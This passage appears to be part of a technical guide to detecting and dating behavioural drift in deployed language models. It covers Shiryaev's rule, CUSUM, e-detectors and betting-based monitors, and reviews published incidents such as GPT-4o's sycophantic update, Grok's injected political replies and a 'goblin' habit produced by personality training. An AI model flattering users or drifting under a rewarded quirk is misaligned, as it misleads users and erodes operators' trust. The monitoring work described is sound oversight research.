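Albert Shiryaev solved the daily version of the problem in the 1960s. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, set out the solution in two steps. Let pₙ₋₁ be yesterday's probability that drift has begun, and let ρ be the chance that it begins on any given day. Before today's count arrives, the probability rises a little, because drift may have begun since yesterday:

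p̃ = pₙ₋₁ + (1 − pₙ₋₁) × ρ

Today's likelihood ratio, rₙ, then moves it up or down:

pₙ = p̃ × rₙ / (p̃ × rₙ + 1 − p̃)

Suppose ρ, the daily chance that drift starts, is 1%. In the ten-day example, the probability of drift is 4.1% after day 7 and rises to 5.05% overnight. Day 8's ratio of 29.5 then raises it to 61%. The table shows the results for this value of ρ and for the three values estimated from the endpoint record.

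| Daily chance of onset | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 61% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.52% (Fireworks) | 2% | 45% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.24% (average endpoint) | 1% | 27% | 71% | 99.7% |
| 0.034% (OpenAI) | 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 98% |

An operator who raises the alarm at a 95% probability of drift does so on day 10 in every row, three days after the most likely onset. At a 50% threshold, the alarm comes on day 8, 9 or 10, depending on the row.

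### Why a fixed threshold is optimal

Shiryaev looked for the alarm rule with the lowest expected penalty, counting a fixed penalty for a false alarm and a smaller one for each day of delay. He proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm the first time the probability of drift reaches a fixed threshold. Under his assumptions, today's probability captures everything in the record that is relevant to the future, so the threshold stays the same from day to day, and a probability of 80% calls for the same decision on day 10 as on day 300.

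The proof assumes that drift has the same chance of beginning every day, which would be false if the provider released updates on a regular schedule. It also assumes that the operator knows the distribution of the counts before and after the onset, that the counts are independent, and that each day of delay does the same amount of harm. Halme and Koivunen report that the rule remains close to optimal for many dependent processes and other priors when the operator tolerates very few false alarms. If the damage from delay compounds, as it can in financial markets, a modified version of another rule, CUSUM, suits the problem better.

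The threshold also limits false alarms. If the statistical model and prior are right, an alarm at 95% has at most a 5% chance of being false. The chance is usually lower because the probability tends to jump past the threshold, as it did on day 10 when it went from 91% to 99.9%.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Suppose a false alarm costs the operator $5,000 in engineers' time, and each bad answer costs $2. The assistant gives 5,000 answers a day, so if the share of bad answers drifts from 5% to 10%, there are 250 more bad answers a day, which cost $500.

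If the operator raises the alarm today with a probability of drift p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × $5,000. Waiting until tomorrow costs at least p × $500, because a drifted model would run for another day. The operator should therefore stop waiting once p × $500 exceeds (1 − p) × $5,000. With F for the cost of a false alarm and D for the cost of a day's delay, this happens when:

p > F / (F + D)

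In this case the best threshold is at most 91%. It may be lower, because the comparison assumes that waiting causes no loss beyond that one day.

A similar comparison gives a lower limit. Imagine an operator who has already decided to raise the alarm tomorrow, whatever tomorrow's count is. Waiting can then help only if drift begins in the meantime and turns a false alarm into a true one. That benefit is worth (1 − p) × ρ × F, and it exceeds the cost of delay, p × D, as long as:

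p < ρF / (ρF + D)

With a 1% daily chance of onset, the operator should always wait while the probability is below 9%.

The exact threshold lies between 9% and 91%, depending on how much the operator expects to learn from tomorrow's count. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) derives it from a Bellman equation, which compares the expected loss from raising the alarm now with the expected loss from waiting and then choosing optimally. The threshold has no simple formula, but a numerical approximation puts it at about 87% in this example. It is near the upper limit because another day's 200 prompts usually show whether the model has drifted. The operator should therefore wait on day 8, when the probability of drift is 61%, and raise the alarm on day 9, when it is 91%.

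The upper limit can also be used to work out how harmful a false alarm must be to justify a given threshold. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if a false alarm does at least as much harm as 19 days of delay. A threshold that high may be reasonable if an alarm means withdrawing a product, but it is hard to justify if an alarm only means emailing an engineer.

The threshold for acting on possible drift should be lower when the action costs less. Sending another 1,000 graded prompts might cost $10 and would usually show the same day whether the rate had doubled. By the same comparison, this is worth doing once the probability of drift passes about 2%, which happens on day 7.

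### The dispute over repeated checking

Each morning's p-value check adds another chance of a false alarm. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated this with 100 random numbers whose true average never changed. They tested the average after the 20th number and after each later one, with a 5% threshold. In 23% of the simulations, at least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm. With 81 separate samples the figure would have been 98%, but it was lower because the tests shared most of their data.

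Many Bayesians hold that a posterior probability needs no correction for repeated looks at the data. Deng and colleagues prove a version of this claim. Among all tests that stop when the posterior odds are K to 1, the hypothesis is true in K cases for every one in which it is false, regardless of how often anyone looked. They also simulated 100,000 experiments without early stopping, half of them with a real effect. A Bayes factor close to 2.1 came up about 4,000 times with a real effect and about 2,000 times without one.

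The theorem holds only if the prior odds are right, the decision to stop depends solely on data already seen, and the calculation includes all of those data. An operator who drops an uneventful fortnight from the record loses the guarantee.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, focus on the prior. They reran simulations that other researchers had used to defend repeated checking. Those simulations drew the size of each effect from the same prior that the analysis used. When they instead fixed the effect at one plausible size, the stated odds were slightly wrong for samples of a set size, and much further off when sampling could stop early once the odds reached 10 to 1. In the tests that stopped early, the stated odds were well above the true odds.

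The objection matters in practice because few people believe their priors literally. De Heide and Grünwald apply the Cauchy distribution, a common default prior for effect sizes, to a trial of a new fertiliser and call it highly unrealistic for that case. Its tails are so heavy that it implies a more than one in twenty chance that the fertiliser will make two-metre corn grow to eight metres.

The operator faces the same problem with the daily chance of onset. Suppose the operator assumes 1% but the true figure is 0.034%, as estimated for OpenAI's endpoints. When the stated probability of drift is exactly 95%, the stated odds are 19 to 1 but the true odds are about 0.65 to 1, so alarms raised at that level are right only 39% of the time.

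Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "handling" repeated checks. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) separates the questions of whether the formula's result depends on the reason for stopping, whether the stated odds match real frequencies, and whether false alarms stay rare when nothing has changed. Deng and colleagues prove that the odds match the frequencies, given the right prior. An operator who wants false alarms to stay rare for a model that never changes needs a separate guarantee.

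For AI monitoring, the critics have the stronger practical point because nobody yet has a well-tested prior for drift. But correcting for the number of mornings would not fix a wrong prior. It is more useful to repeat the calculation with several values for the daily chance of drift, as in the table, and to count how many alarms at 95% turn out to be real.

### Alarms that need no prior on the date

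Other rules don't use the daily chance of onset. They limit false alarms through the average run length, the average number of days before a false alarm if the model never changes.

The oldest such limits come from factories, where Walter Shewhart proposed in the 1920s that an alarm should sound whenever a single reading fell outside set limits. With a limit of about 19.2 bad answers, which is three standard deviations above the baseline, this alarm would sound on day 10 of the example. It ignores all earlier readings, so it is slow to detect small changes.

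CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the logarithms of the daily ratios and resets it to zero whenever it goes negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log rₙ)

When the total is positive, its exponential is the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting onset. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds up the ratios for all possible onsets instead:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × rₙ

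This is the running total that the operator used earlier to check the Bayes factor. For either rule, an alarm threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 days.

| Statistic | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, as a likelihood ratio | 3.1 | 92 | 610 | 80,248 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 4.2 | 154 | 1,024 | 134,679 |

At that threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts raises the alarm on day 9 and CUSUM on day 10. Shiryaev–Roberts sums the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates, while CUSUM uses only the largest, so Shiryaev–Roberts can't be later when both use the same threshold. Using the same threshold puts CUSUM at a slight disadvantage, because its true average run length at 1,000 is longer than the guarantee.

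Halme and Koivunen adjusted the thresholds by simulation so that CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's rule all had an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the shortest delay in the worst case, when the change came at the start. The other rules were faster for later changes, so they would suit an operator who expects a long stable period first.

Neither statistic is a probability of drift, but the operator can convert the Shiryaev–Roberts value into approximate odds by multiplying it by the daily chance of onset. On day 9, the average endpoint's daily chance of 0.24% gives odds of about 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 71%, as in Shiryaev's calculation. The rule limits false alarms without a prior, but the operator still needs a prior to judge whether a particular alarm is likely to be true.

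Every rule involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. For long average run lengths γ, the shortest possible worst-case delay is roughly log γ / I, where I is the average logarithm of the daily ratio once the model has drifted. For a drift from 5% to 10%, I is 4.1 per day, so a run length of 1,000 days means a delay of about 1.7 days. For a drift to only 7%, I is 0.75 per day and the delay is about nine days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds half a day in the first case and three days in the second.

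### E-detectors

In their classical forms, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts still need the exact distribution of the score before the drift. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) relaxes this requirement with a betting argument. A gambler stakes a new dollar every day on the claim that the model has changed, and leaves earlier winnings in play. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's total wealth can't on average exceed the number of dollars staked, which equals the number of days. Shin and colleagues call any statistic with this bound an e-detector. If the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches $1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days.

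The same bets can be fair or worse for many baselines at once. The operator's daily ratio averages 1 when the bad-answer rate is exactly 5% and less than 1 when the rate is lower. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is therefore an e-detector for any baseline of 5% or less, even one that varies within that range. Shin and colleagues also tracked the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, their method detected the team's improvement during the season after LeBron James returned.

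A detector can have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms if a few very long runs raise the average, as *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out. E-detectors rule this out. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that their chance of a false alarm in the first m days is at most m divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, that is at most 3% in the first 30 days.

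An operator could demand a stricter guarantee, such as at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues warn that the detection delay then grows with the monitor's age, so a drift in the third year would take longer to detect than the same drift in the first month.

### Betting on an unknown kind of change

All these rules need a score that the operator chose in advance. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let a program learn what to look for as texts or images arrive:

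1. The program estimates when a change may have happened and trains a classifier to tell the observations after that point from those before it.
2. The classifier scores the next observation between 0 and 1.
3. The program subtracts the classifier's average score on a calibration set, a group of 30 observations from before any change. The difference is the return on the bet.
4. It updates the wealth to (1 + previous wealth) × (1 + 0.5 × return), and raises the alarm at a chosen threshold.

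If every return were 0.4, the wealth would pass a threshold of 300 after 22 observations. The classifier can change between observations, but it must never be trained on the calibration set. Otherwise it could learn the quirks of those 30 examples and win bets when the model's behaviour had not changed.

The program estimates the baseline from a calibration set, so the limit on false alarms holds exactly only as that set grows without bound. In simulations, 30 calibration examples were enough. With ten, the average run length fell short of the most demanding target, 10,000 observations.

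Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of the program. One used embeddings, and another had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the data. An ensemble averaged the wealth of those two. They tested them on three kinds of data:

- Restaurant reviews, where the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The version with questions was fastest and the ensemble came second. The language model worked out that it should ask about ambience.
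- Bird photographs, where yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one test and white crowns from 30% to 95% in another. The ensemble was fastest in both, followed by the version with questions.
- Clinical notes from a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where doctors edit drafts by an AI scribe. The vendor had updated the scribe's model on 25 February 2026. The ensemble and the version with embeddings were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts.

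In the tests on reviews and notes, the adaptive programs beat monitors with a fixed target. For the reviews, even a fixed monitor that was set to detect ambience from the start was slow, because its written description of the change matched the data poorly.

The questions also helped explain the alarm. In one run on the clinical notes, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical material fell from 93% to 60%, which matched what the doctors had noticed. A typical run with questions cost $2.26 for the reviews and $13.59 for the notes.

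The clinical test is the closest of the three to an operator's problem, but it covers a single known update. Zhou and colleagues drew notes at random from the 60 days before and the 60 days after the update, so ordinary variation from week to week could not cause false alarms. They checked the false alarm rate on unchanged data only for reviews and birds, and only for the versions without a language model. They argue that the false alarm guarantee also holds for the versions with one, because the language model only chooses the classifier's features. The guarantee would fail if the provider changed that language model during monitoring.

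### Many behaviours and many endpoints

An operator who tracks 30 behaviours on each of ten endpoints has 300 series. Suppose each series has 200 daily prompts and a 5% baseline rate of bad answers, and the operator raises an alarm when a day's p-value is below 1%. An alarm then takes at least 19 bad answers in a day. Even with no drift, the operator will get almost two false alarms a day across the 300 series. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes how engineers usually start to ignore such alarms or switch them off.

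The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% by the number of tests. It then takes 25 bad answers to trigger the alarm, and false alarms fall to about one every four months. But if the model has drifted to 10%, the chance of detecting the drift on any one day falls from 63% to 14%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found the same trade-off in simulations of 30-day monitoring periods.

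Monitoring many series also shortens the average run length between false alarms. If each of 300 series has one false alarm in 1,000 days on average, the operator gets one about every three days. To restore an overall average of one in 1,000 days, the operator must raise the threshold from 1,000 to 300,000. The Shiryaev–Roberts total in the ten-day example is still below 300,000 on day 10.

Halme and Koivunen show that using the same posterior probability threshold for every series limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, regardless of the number of series. Suppose drift has a 0.1% chance of starting each day in each series. The operator should expect about 110 drifts a year and, with a 95% threshold, at most about six false alarms. That is acceptable, since nearly every alarm engineers investigate will be real.

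This guarantee again depends on the prior. If drift is ten times rarer than the prior assumes, then when an alarm is raised at exactly 95%, the true odds of drift are 1.9 to 1, so about a third of such alarms are false.

The 300 series are also not separate problems, because one update can shift many behaviours on the same day. Halme and Koivunen describe a method by Xie and Siegmund that uses this. It assumes that the change affects each series with some probability a. In a simple version with known rates, let Lⱼ be the likelihood ratio of series j for a given onset day. The combined ratio is the product, over all the series, of:

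1 − a + a × Lⱼ

Suppose an update affects six of an endpoint's 30 behaviours. Each of the six has a ratio of 30, and each of the others has a ratio of 0.2. With a at 20%, the six contribute a factor of 6.8 each and the other 24 contribute a factor of 0.84 each, so the combined ratio is about 1,500. If the operator had assumed that exactly one behaviour changed, without knowing which, the combined ratio would be the average of the 30 ratios, or about 6.

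Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors in different behaviours' scores are independent. If one grader marks all 30 behaviours and is harsher than usual one day, all the ratios rise together and the product exaggerates the evidence. The operator can look for shared errors by checking whether the 30 scores tend to rise and fall on the same days during the stable period.

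## How precisely the onset can be dated

An alarm rarely sounds on the day a model changes. The release date is the day the provider deploys whatever causes the change. The onset is the first day the drift is present in the operator's score. The first visible effect is a count or a wave of complaints that stands out from normal variation. The alarm comes last, when the evidence reaches the operator's threshold.

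In the ten-day example, the most likely onset was day 7. The 16 bad answers that day were still within the normal range of roughly 4 to 16, so the first visible effect was the 19 bad answers on day 8. With a 95% threshold, the alarm came on day 10. If the provider had installed new software on day 5 and sent traffic to it on day 7, the installation, onset, first visible effect and alarm would all fall on different days.

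The cause can be much older than the onset of the drift. One of the faults that degraded Claude in August 2025 came from a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. Anthropic explains that a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and its engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The bug had therefore existed for at least eight months before it had any effect. An estimate of the onset date would have pointed to the removal of the workaround, which was the right change to undo.

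Status notices can also leave the onset unclear. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted at 11:02 am on 27 October 2026, announced an investigation into three parts of OpenAI's API but gave no start time for the problem. An operator can use such a notice to rule out later onsets, but not to determine how much earlier the problem began.

### Why later data stop narrowing the interval

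The next table shows the same calculation for the ten-day example at the end of each day from day 8 onward, with a 1% prior probability that a drift began at some point in the record. It adds an eleventh day with 20 bad answers.

| Record up to | Probability of drift | Onset on day 7 | Onset on days 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | 16% | 60% | 99% |
| Day 9 | 53% | 60% | 99% |
| Day 10 | 99.3% | 60% | 98% |
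| Day 11 | 99.99% | 60% | 98% |

The probability of drift rises from 16% to near certainty, but the posterior over onset dates barely changes. As before, only day 6's count can distinguish an onset on day 6 from one on day 7. Day 11's count is 62 times as probable under either onset date as it is without drift, so it multiplies both likelihood ratios by 62 and leaves their relative size unchanged.

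If the operator doesn't know the drifted rate, later data can still help a little by improving the estimate of that rate. But at best they make the interval for the onset date about as narrow as it would be if the operator had known the rate from the start.

How precisely the onset can be dated depends mainly on how much evidence each day near it supplies. This evidence can be measured in nats, the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After the behaviour's rate rises from 5% to 10%, an average day supplies 4.1 nats, but after a rise from 5% to 7.5% it supplies 1.1, which triples the odds. The days just before the onset also matter, because their low counts are evidence against an earlier date.

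| Drifted rate | Evidence for drift per day after the onset | Evidence against an earlier date per day before it | Size of the 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 nats | 3.3 nats | 2 days |
| 7.5% | 1.1 nats | 1.0 nats | 6 days |
| 6% | 0.2 nats | 0.2 nats | 32 days |

These sizes assume known rates, a flat prior, a long record and daily counts that always equal their averages. Real counts fluctuate, which usually makes the set larger. In the ten-day example, the set had three days instead of two.

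Small drifts are therefore much harder to date than to detect. Sixty days at 6% provide about 12 nats of evidence, as much as three days at 10%, so an operator who waits that long can be nearly certain that the model has drifted. But the 95% set for the onset date would still cover about a month, and another year of data would not shrink it.

More data from the days around the onset narrows the range of plausible onset dates. At 200 prompts a day, a baseline day has about an 8% chance of producing a count that looks more like drift, and a drifted day has a 9% chance of looking like the baseline. At 1,000 prompts a day, both chances fall to about 0.1%. An operator can get more data about last week by grading the model's stored answers to customers, since it is too late to send that model more prompts. This requires a baseline from an earlier period of the same traffic.

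Auditors can use stored session files to measure a behaviour that nobody thought to measure before the drift. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, in an outside audit of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, analysed 6,852 stored session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first.

### Intervals that are narrow and wrong

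A step model gives a wrong date with a misleadingly narrow range when the drift is gradual. Suppose the count of bad answers stays at its baseline of 10 a day for ten days, then rises by one a day from day 11, the true onset, until it levels off at 20 on day 20. If the operator assumes a sudden jump from 5% to 10%, the most likely onset is day 15, the first day whose count is more probable at the 10% rate than at the 5% rate. The 95% set is days 13 to 17, and day 11 gets a probability of 0.1%. Waiting longer does not correct this, because the later counts fit all of these dates equally well. The ramp model described earlier would help, provided the operator included it before seeing the result.

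Rare checks cause a different error, often because the software ignores the days between them. For example, an operator who sends 200 prompts once a week, on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, counts 10, 9, 21 and 20 bad answers. A program that treats these as four consecutive readings puts 98% of the onset posterior on the third. The drift could have begun on any day from 15 to 21, and with a flat prior over days, each of the seven has a probability of about 14%. A careless analyst would report only that it began on day 21, the date of the third reading.

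The drift may also predate the record. Suppose the operator knows the 5% baseline from an old test but waits 30 days before starting daily measurements, and the first three counts are 20, 19 and 21. The program gives day 1 a probability of 98% because it is the earliest date on the list. But a drift that began at any time during the gap would have produced the same counts. Once the operator adds those 30 days to the list with equal priors, the probability of day 1 falls to about 3%. The 1970 limit on India's onset in the sex-ratio model had a similar but smaller effect. When an interval touches the start of the record, the operator should read it as "by this date".

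Two real onsets can look like uncertainty about the date of one. Suppose a fault doubles the bad answers from 10 to 20 a day on days 11 to 13, the provider repairs it for four days, and it returns for good on day 18. A statistical model that allows only one, permanent onset gives day 18 a probability of 69% and day 11 a probability of 26%. A reader would conclude that drift began on one of these days, probably day 18, when it began on both. The probabilities are also sensitive to the length of the repair. If it had lasted three days, day 11 would have had about 87%. If the onset posterior has two separate peaks, it is worth plotting the daily counts and trying a model with several changes, which a later section covers.

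Finally, the range of onset dates can be narrow even when there was probably no drift. For example, ten daily counts might be 9, 11, 8, 12, 10, 13, 9, 10, 11 and 16. A model that has not drifted reaches 16 about once every three weeks, and with a 1% prior the probability of drift is only 0.3%. Yet the 95% set for the onset is days 9 and 10, which is narrower than in the example with a real drift. This is because the set assumes that a drift occurred, and with these counts it could only have started at the very end. A dashboard should therefore hide the dates until the probability of drift is high enough to justify action.

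### Confidence sets after an alarm

Credible intervals depend on the prior over dates, and operators often have little basis for one. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, offer an alternative that needs no such prior. Their method takes any alarm rule, together with the data up to the alarm, and returns a set of possible onset dates. If T is the true onset, A is the day of the alarm and C is the set, the guarantee for a 95% set is:

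P(T is in C, given that A ≥ T) ≥ 95%

The new method's guarantee holds for records of any length and for every onset that the monitor has some chance of reaching without a false alarm. Earlier methods worked only with CUSUM and were accurate only in the limit of late onsets and rare false alarms. The new method works with any alarm rule that the operator can run on simulated data, even a complicated machine-learning program.

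The condition A ≥ T means that the alarm came at or after the onset. Saha and Ramdas prove that the coverage guarantee needs this condition for the usual alarm rules, which eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. After a false alarm, the onset lies in the future or never comes, so no set of past dates can contain it. Without the condition, a set of past dates could have 95% coverage only if the rule had at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm.

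In one simulation, with the onset at observation 500 and a coverage target of 90%, the confidence sets contained the onset in 90.2% of the runs with a true alarm but in only 54.6% of all runs. In many of the other runs, the alarm came before the onset. A confidence set, like a credible interval, therefore does not establish whether a drift occurred.

The simplest version works as follows when the operator knows both rates:

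1. Run the alarm rule on many simulated records without drift. For each day t, let sₜ be the share of these records in which no alarm has sounded before day t.
2. For each day t up to the real alarm, look for the strongest evidence against an onset on that day. For every earlier day j, multiply the daily ratios from j to t − 1, which gives the evidence that the drift had already begun by then. For every day j from t onward, multiply the ratios from t to j and take the inverse, which gives the evidence that the model had still not drifted. Call the largest of all these numbers Mₜ.
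3. Keep day t in the set if Mₜ is below 2 / (α × sₜ), where α is 5% for a 95% set.

In the ten-day example, CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000 raised the alarm on day 10. False alarms are so unlikely within ten days that sₜ is about 1 and the limit in step 3 is about 40. Days 6, 7 and 8 have values of 3.0, 0.3 and 3.1, so they stay in the set. Days 5 and 9 have values of 85 and 92, which are above the limit, so they drop out. The 95% confidence set is days 6 to 8, the same as the credible set.

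The two can differ when the monitor has been running for a long time. If the same ten counts had arrived after the monitor had run for its average run length, about 37% of the undrifted simulations would have lasted that long without an alarm. The limit would rise to about 109, and days 5 and 9 would return to the set. Saha and Ramdas argue that this widening is unavoidable for any set with their guarantee.

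A second version simulates records with an onset on each candidate day, runs the alarm rule on them and calculates the limit from the resulting values of Mₜ. It takes more computing, and the operator has to specify what drifted data look like, but it usually gives smaller sets. It also allows dependence between days if the operator knows its form.

Saha and Ramdas tested both versions on normally distributed data whose average rose by one standard deviation. Each observation after such a rise carries half a nat, which lies between the operator's rises to 6% and 7.5%. These are averages over 500 runs with an onset at observation 500:

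| What the method knew | Target | Coverage, simple / simulated | Set size, simple / simulated | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both averages | 90% | 94.2% / 90.8% | 12.2 / 9.3 | 13.2 |
| The baseline, and a lower limit of 0.75 on the new average | 92.5% | 96.9% / 96.8% | 16.2 / 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Only that the baseline was at most 0.25 and the new average at least 0.75 | 90% | 98.2% / 97.6% | 23.8 / 24.5 | 24.1 |

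The sets of possible onset dates were roughly twice as large when the averages were unknown, and they covered the true onset more often than required. They also spanned about as much time as the drift took to detect, so an operator can probably date the onset only to within a period about as long as the detection delay.

They also compared the simulation-based version with a method Wu published in 2007. When the rise was half a standard deviation at observation 100 and the target was 90%, Wu's sets contained the onset in 83.8% of the runs with true alarms, compared with 91.6% for the simulation-based sets. Wu's sets were also slightly larger, at about 40 observations compared with 35.

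For an operator, the confidence set is most useful as a check on the prior. If it is much wider than the credible set, the credible set is probably narrow partly because of the operator's assumptions about dates. The confidence set can't replace the credible set, because it doesn't rank its dates by probability, and an engineer with a list of deployments wants to know where to look first. It also requires a good baseline, because its guarantee depends on either a known distribution before the drift or a range of distributions with an identifiable worst case.

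### What dating would have had to achieve in known incidents

Companies have published dates for several changes in the behaviour of their models, so an outside estimate can be compared with what an investigator would have needed. The table uses these published dates. Where a company did not say when it recognised a fault, the repair date is the latest it could have done so.

| Incident | Onset | Share affected | Recognised | Delay |
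|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic | 24–25 April 2025 | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT once the rollout was complete | 27 April | 2–3 days |
| Grok's replies turn to South African politics | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 am | Not published | Same day | Hours |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | Late August | About three weeks |
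| Claude inserts stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Not published | By 2 September | Up to 8 days |
| Claude's token selection fails | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Not published | By 4 September | Up to 10 days |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | Most users, who kept the default | By 7 April | Up to 34 days |
| Claude Code loses earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | By 10 April | Up to 15 days |
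| Claude Code gets a brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | Not published | By 20 April | Up to 4 days |

The GPT-4o update would have been the easiest to date for someone tracking the right score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. Suppose an observer had been measuring sycophantic answers with 200 prompts a day, and the rate doubled from 5% to 10%. An average count of 20 such answers on both Saturday and Sunday would have raised the probability of drift to about 91%, assuming the average endpoint's daily chance of onset. That would have justified an alarm on Sunday, the same day OpenAI recognised the problem.

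OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. An outsider would have had to test ChatGPT itself, because the account describes an update to the model there. Daily scores would also soon have become hard to interpret, because OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours, so the scores would have reflected several changes within a week.

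Even a one-day error in dating the onset would have mattered for a review of past conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so each extra day could add tens of millions of people's conversations to the review.

The change in Grok's behaviour had to be dated to within hours, because a daily check could have missed the whole episode. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, which attributes the episode to an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 am "PST". Pacific clocks are on daylight time in May, so the stated time could be off by an hour. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies about South Africa stopped within a few hours and that xAI's explanation came late the next day.

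An hourly check could have dated the onset with very few prompts because the behaviour was so unusual. If an undrifted model brings up South African politics in one of every 1,000 unrelated replies and the drifted model does so in half, a single such reply supplies 6.2 nats of evidence, more than the operator's 200 daily prompts supply on an average day. But somebody would have had to choose that topic in advance. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, which was some warning that prompt changes were worth watching.

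The Claude routing error is the hardest case in the table. If a misrouted request produced a bad answer half the time, compared with 5% normally, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate from 5% to only 5.36%. All the daily checks from 5 to 28 August would then supply about 0.6 nats of evidence in total, which would not even double the odds of drift. With 16% of requests misrouted, as in the worst hour, a single day would supply about 8 nats. Whatever interval it reported, no reasonable method could have recovered the 5 August start date from 200 prompts a day.

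The onset also differed between users. Anthropic explains that routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offers Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Two careful operators could therefore have reached different but correct conclusions about whether the answers they received had drifted.

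An operator would have needed about 1,000 prompts a day, as discussed above, to tell the deployments of 25 and 26 August apart by date alone, even for a fault that doubled the rate of bad answers. Scoring each model separately would have been easier. The stray characters affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while the token-selection fault was confirmed only on Haiku 3.5, so drift in Haiku alone would have pointed to the token-selection fault even without a precise date.

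The published dates are uncertain by about a day, so an estimate that misses one by a day may not be wrong. Anthropic's account places the token-selection change on 25 August in one passage and on 26 August in another. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes an earlier notice that dates the end of that fault to 5 September, whereas Anthropic's later account dates the rollback on Haiku 3.5 to 4 September. The company was also still finding out which models the fault had reached, and added Opus 3 to the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), only on 12 September.

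Faults that produce error messages show how much of the delay comes from measurement. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail. Anthropic posted its first notice six minutes later, at 17:29 (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). Failed requests can be counted across all customers' traffic without a grader.

The Claude Code changes of 2026 would have violated the assumption of a single onset. By the dates in Anthropic's account, the lower reasoning effort and the caching bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. After the caching bug was fixed on 10 April, none of the three changes was active until the brevity instruction took effect on 16 April. A score sensitive to all three would have worsened twice, recovered in two steps and worsened again within seven weeks.

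Anthropic's own staff could not easily notice the problem. InfoQ reports that they were using different builds of the tool from the public. According to Anthropic, an unrelated change to how the tool displayed the model's reasoning also suppressed the caching bug in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Some drifts have no definite start date. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but it says the habit may have started earlier. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced much of the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors that mentioned creatures.

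A general sample of answers would have been nearly useless for dating the rise in mentions of "goblin". If the word had originally appeared in one answer in 10,000, a rise of 175% would supply only about 0.02 nats of evidence a day from 200 prompts. The operator would need about 200 days to gather as much evidence as one day of doubled bad answers supplies. Sampling the Nerdy personality would have been far better, because it produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which makes the word about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026, and mentions fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which had never offered the personality but had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

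## When the baseline is wrongly estimated or the measurement changes

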